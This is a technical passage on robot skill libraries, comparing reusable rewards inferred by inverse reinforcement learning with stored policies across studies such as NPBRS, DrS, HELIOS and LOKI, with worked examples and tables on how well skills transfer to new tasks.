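Now the ledge gets wet, and the robot has a 10 per cent chance of slipping off when it steps onto it. A robot that copies the policy still nearly always takes the ledge. What a robot with the reward should do depends on the penalty d for falling, because the ledge is now worth

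0.9 × 9 − 0.1d = 8.1 − 0.1d.

Raising d from 0 to 20 lowers the ledge's value from 8.1 to 6.1, which makes the safer route the better choice instead of the ledge.

We can't tell from the demonstrations which penalty is right. On the dry ledge, carrying on is worth 10 and stepping off is worth −d, where d is the penalty. Even if d were 0, a softmax demonstrator would step off only about twice in a billion visits, so the absence of falls is almost no evidence about the size of d.

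Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, study this problem for whole demonstrations. Rewards that explain a behaviour equally well can lead to different behaviour in a new environment. Picking any one is optimistic, and planning for the worst one can be too cautious. NPBRS keeps a single reward for each skill, so a robot that reuses those rewards takes the optimistic approach.

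Lazzati and Metelli instead average over a bounded set of rewards that fit the behaviour. They derive a formula for this average reward. Because a policy's value is linear in the reward, the best policy for the average reward is also the policy that does best on average. On the wet ledge, if all penalties from 0 to 20 are equally probable, the average is 10, the ledge is worth 7.1, and the robot takes the safer route. If the range is only 0 to 10, the ledge is worth 7.6 and the robot takes it. The robot's route therefore depends on which rewards are included in the average. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1, though apparently neutral, makes some policies more probable than others before there are any demonstrations. Their own priors remove this bias, but the demonstrator's actual penalty for falling cannot be learned from any prior.

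A reusable reward also needs features that mean the same thing in the new task. In Ranchod's simulated arm test, the features measured how close the hand was to each object in 3D space, and the program calculated the hand's position from the joint angles. The program could do the same for a different arm, using that arm's joints. But a reward for being close to the coffee doesn't help a robot fetch tea unless someone chooses to substitute the tea for the coffee. Ranchod suggests using a neural network to learn the features, which would save the analyst some work, but the learned features might not mean the same thing in another kitchen.

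The robot also has to know or learn its new dynamics. NPBRS can learn the original robot's dynamics from the demonstrations, but a different robot has no demonstrations of its own and would have to explore or use a simulator. It then has to solve a planning problem for every skill before it can use the whole library. Ranchod expects this to take a lot of computation as the library grows.

A large library also makes it harder to choose among skills. Making a mocha takes 16 commands, and expanding the library from eight skills to 100 would raise the number of possible 16-command sequences from about 10²² to about 10³³, even if the mocha needed none of the added skills. Ranchod suggests that the robot could prepare only the skills that seem useful for the task, perhaps by consulting descriptions of each skill's goal.

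### Reusing rewards for stages defined by hand

Mu and colleagues' method, DrS, lets robots reuse rewards for parts of a task, although a person defines the parts. Opening a cabinet door, for example, has three stages: approaching the handle, grasping it and pulling, and letting go while keeping the door steady. The user writes two simple tests to check whether the robot has grasped the handle and whether the door is open far enough.

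For each stage k, a classifier learns to distinguish attempts that got past the stage from attempts that didn't. The reward for reaching a state s′ in stage k is

R(s′) = k + ⅓ tanh(Dₖ(s′)),

where Dₖ is the classifier's output. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, rewards in stage 1 lie between 0.67 and 1.33, and those in stage 2 between 1.67 and 2.33. The robot therefore always gets more for being in a later stage, and the classifier guides it within each one.

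Mu and colleagues tested DrS in simulation on more than 1,000 variants of three kinds of task: picking up and placing objects, opening cabinet doors, and turning taps. They learned the rewards on some variants and used them to train new agents from scratch on others. These agents did better and needed less experience than agents rewarded only for success. On some tasks, they did about as well as agents trained with a hand-written reward.

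This is good evidence that rewards can be reused, but it doesn't show how well the rewards from NPBRS would transfer. DrS learns from a robot's own attempts, including its failures. A robot training on the ledge would probably have fallen off, and the classifier would have learned from the fall. NPBRS has only the demonstrations, and Mu and colleagues warn that a reward learned from a fixed data set can be wrong in states the data don't include. The new tasks also had the same success criteria as the old ones, so DrS didn't have to combine stages from different tasks.

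### Turning segments into options

Whether the library stores rewards or policies, the robot needs rules for when it can start a skill and when to stop. The NPBRS labels show where each skill starts and ends in the recordings, but they don't provide rules for new tasks. An option includes these rules. It consists of a set of states in which the skill can start, a policy, and a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

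Cockcroft, Mawjee and colleagues, a team that included Ranchod, turned NPBRS segments into options in *Learning Options from Demonstration using Skill Segmentation*. The recordings contain examples of states in which a skill started, but no examples of states in which it can't start. An ordinary classifier needs both kinds. The researchers therefore used a one-class support vector machine, which transforms the example states mathematically and looks for a small sphere that contains most of them. It minimises

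r² + (1/νn) Σᵢ ξᵢ,

where r is the sphere's radius, n is the number of examples, and ξᵢ is a penalty if example i lies outside. The setting ν limits the proportion of examples left outside, and the researchers set it to 0.1. They fitted one sphere to the first states of each skill's segments and another to the last states. The option can start anywhere in the first sphere and always stops when it enters the second.

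The researchers tested whether the skills could be reused on a grid with four rooms connected by hallways. They generated all 5,000 demonstrations with Q-learning, an algorithm that learns by trial and error, although the abstract refers to human demonstrations. Each demonstration had a random start and goal. After running for an hour, NPBRS returned four skills. The options made from these skills ended in or near the hallways and mostly started on the paths between hallways.

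Cockcroft and colleagues then gave these options to an agent that had to learn to reach two particular goals, and averaged the results over 25 runs. The agent took fewer steps from the beginning than one without options, and it learned faster. It did about as well as an agent with hand-designed options, except in the first few episodes. The hand-designed options could start anywhere in a room, whereas the learned ones could start only on certain paths.

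The experiment shows that NPBRS segments can become useful options, but it doesn't test the argument for rewards. The options use the policies from NPBRS, and the agent never optimised the inferred rewards again. The rooms and the possible moves also stayed the same. Even the two goals may not have been new, since the 5,000 demonstrations had random goals.

An option's start and stop sets must also transfer to the new setting. Suppose the coffee option's stopping set consists of joint angles that put the hand near the coffee's old position. If someone moves the coffee, a robot can use the reward to reach the new position, but it may never enter the stopping set. Defining the stopping set by the distance between the hand and the coffee would avoid this.

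Ranchod used the skills only in their original settings, so he left transfer largely untested. He warns that learning them may not be worth the effort if they aren't useful for the new task. He cites earlier work in which learned options helped in related settings, but calls for more research.

### Storing policies instead

Villecroze and colleagues developed a library that stores policies and has no fixed number of skills. Each skill has a neural network for choosing actions and a function that gives its probability of stopping in each state. A skill can start in any state. During training, the program regularly calculates the share of recorded actions that each skill predicts best. It adds a skill only if each of the K existing skills has a share of at least δ/K. With five skills and δ = 0.1, for example, each must have at least 2 per cent of the actions before the program adds a sixth.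 The library therefore tends to end up with one little-used skill.

In a small test, an agent received a message at the start and had to repeat it four steps later, with no reminder in between. A policy that depends only on the current state can't do this, but the agent can succeed by choosing a different skill for each message and sticking with it. The program found about one skill per message, plus the spare skill.

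Villecroze and colleagues also learned skills from recordings of a trained program playing Atari video games. Giving these skills to a new agent as additional actions significantly improved its scores. In most games, the version that didn't fix the number of skills in advance matched the best result from trying different fixed numbers. But each agent played the same game its skills had come from, so the test shows that the skills help a new agent learn that game but doesn't show that they transfer to other tasks.

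*Robotic Long-Horizon Manipulation with Bayesian Non-parametric Skill Priors* (Meng, Yao and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) comes closer to testing skills on new tasks. Its method, HELIOS, divides the recordings into short action sequences of fixed length and represents each as a point in an abstract space. A Dirichlet process mixture groups the points, adding and merging groups during training. On a new task, a high-level policy chooses points and a decoder turns them into actions. HELIOS rewards this policy for completing subtasks and penalises it for choosing points that are improbable in the current state, given the recordings. HELIOS doesn't infer what the demonstrators were trying to achieve.

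In a simulated kitchen, HELIOS learned from 400 recordings of people performing subtasks such as opening a microwave and moving a kettle. The number of groups rose to as many as 12 before settling at six to eight. The robot then had to complete four subtasks in an order that wasn't in the recordings. The table compares HELIOS with SPIRL, an earlier method that uses a single bell-shaped distribution instead of several groups.

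| Test | HELIOS | SPIRL | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, subtasks completed out of 4 | over 3.8 | – | 28.8% |
| Meta-World, ten tasks, average reward | 0.81 | 0.75 | 8.0% |
| LIBERO-Long, ten household tasks, average reward | 1.52 | 1.20 | 26.7% |

Meng and colleagues report an average gain of 21.8 per cent, but the three gains average 21.2 per cent. The stored patterns sped up learning, but HELIOS still trained for 1.5 million steps. The Meta-World recordings came from the same ten tasks that the robot later had to learn.

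Meng and colleagues also report that the robot completed three kitchen subtasks (opening two kinds of cabinet and turning on the top burner) without having seen the necessary skills. They show an example but give no success rate. The subtasks were also probably not new, because another study lists all three among the contents of the same data set.

HELIOS controlled a physical KUKA arm without further training of its policies and succeeded in 80 per cent of trials across five household tasks, with ten trials each. This was possible because the actions specified movements of the hand and gripper instead of the joints. If two arms can move their hands to the same places, a policy may suit both, and a robot doesn't necessarily need a stored reward to use another robot's skills. The argument for storing rewards is stronger when the hands differ, as with the two-finger and three-finger grippers.

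### Skills from several tasks, without rewards

*Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (Zhu, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2026) lists the three subtasks. Its method, LOKI, learned from 71 recordings of three kitchen tasks, each with four subtasks. The recordings were labeled by task but not by subtask.

LOKI first distinguishes behaviour that several tasks share from behaviour specific to one. Opening the microwave counts as a shared skill because it is part of all three tasks. Only one task involves moving the kettle, so LOKI treats that as specific to the task and not transferable. This classification depends on which tasks are in the data, and moving the kettle would become a shared skill if a fourth task also included it. After finding the skills, LOKI makes all recordings of a task follow the same sequence of skills, then trains a policy to imitate the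 actions in each skill.

The abstract reports high success rates and says that the skills solved a new task, but the results section gives no success rate for either the original tasks or a new one. It reports that LOKI detected the end of a skill with 93.7 per cent accuracy, allowing an error of four time steps. When different methods predicted the next step in recordings left out of training, the average squared error was 6.9 and 7.8 for two versions of LOKI, 10.6 and 12.9 for two older skill-based methods, and 2.1 for a single policy without skills. The single policy therefore imitated best, but it relies on the task label, and it would not have learned a label for a new task. Only a test on new tasks could show whether dividing the demonstrations into skills makes up for the worse imitation.

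A stored policy can also be adapted with a few new demonstrations. *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) tested this on a robot that had learned to pick up cubes and now had to pick up a soft sponge. The robot succeeded 5 per cent of the time with ten sponge demonstrations alone, and 70 per cent of the time when it could also use the earlier cube demonstrations. When someone is available to give ten demonstrations, a reward should be judged against this approach as well as against an unchanged policy.

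### Has anyone compared the two?

No study appears to have compared stored rewards with stored policies on the same new task, using skills from segmented demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli compare a copied policy with newly optimised rewards in one new environment, but they don't segment the demonstrations. Cockcroft and colleagues had both a reward and a policy for each skill, but their experiment used only the policies. HELIOS and LOKI don't infer rewards.

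The examples above suggest that the answer would depend on what changes.

| Change | Stored policy | Stored reward |
|---|---|---|
| The coffee is in a new place | works if movements are relative to the coffee | works if the features measure closeness to the coffee |
| Something blocks the usual path | may run into the obstacle | can plan around it, if the reward penalises collisions |
| A different arm with a similar hand | may work if actions specify hand movements | needs the new arm's dynamics |
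| A different kind of hand | probably needs retraining | may work after new planning, if the features still apply |

An experiment could test these predictions by changing one thing at a time and giving both methods the same segments and new data. For instance, one robot could use ten new demonstrations to adapt its policy, while the other used the same ten to learn the new dynamics. Repeating the test with hand-labelled segments would show whether a failure came from the segmentation or from the way the robot stored its skills.
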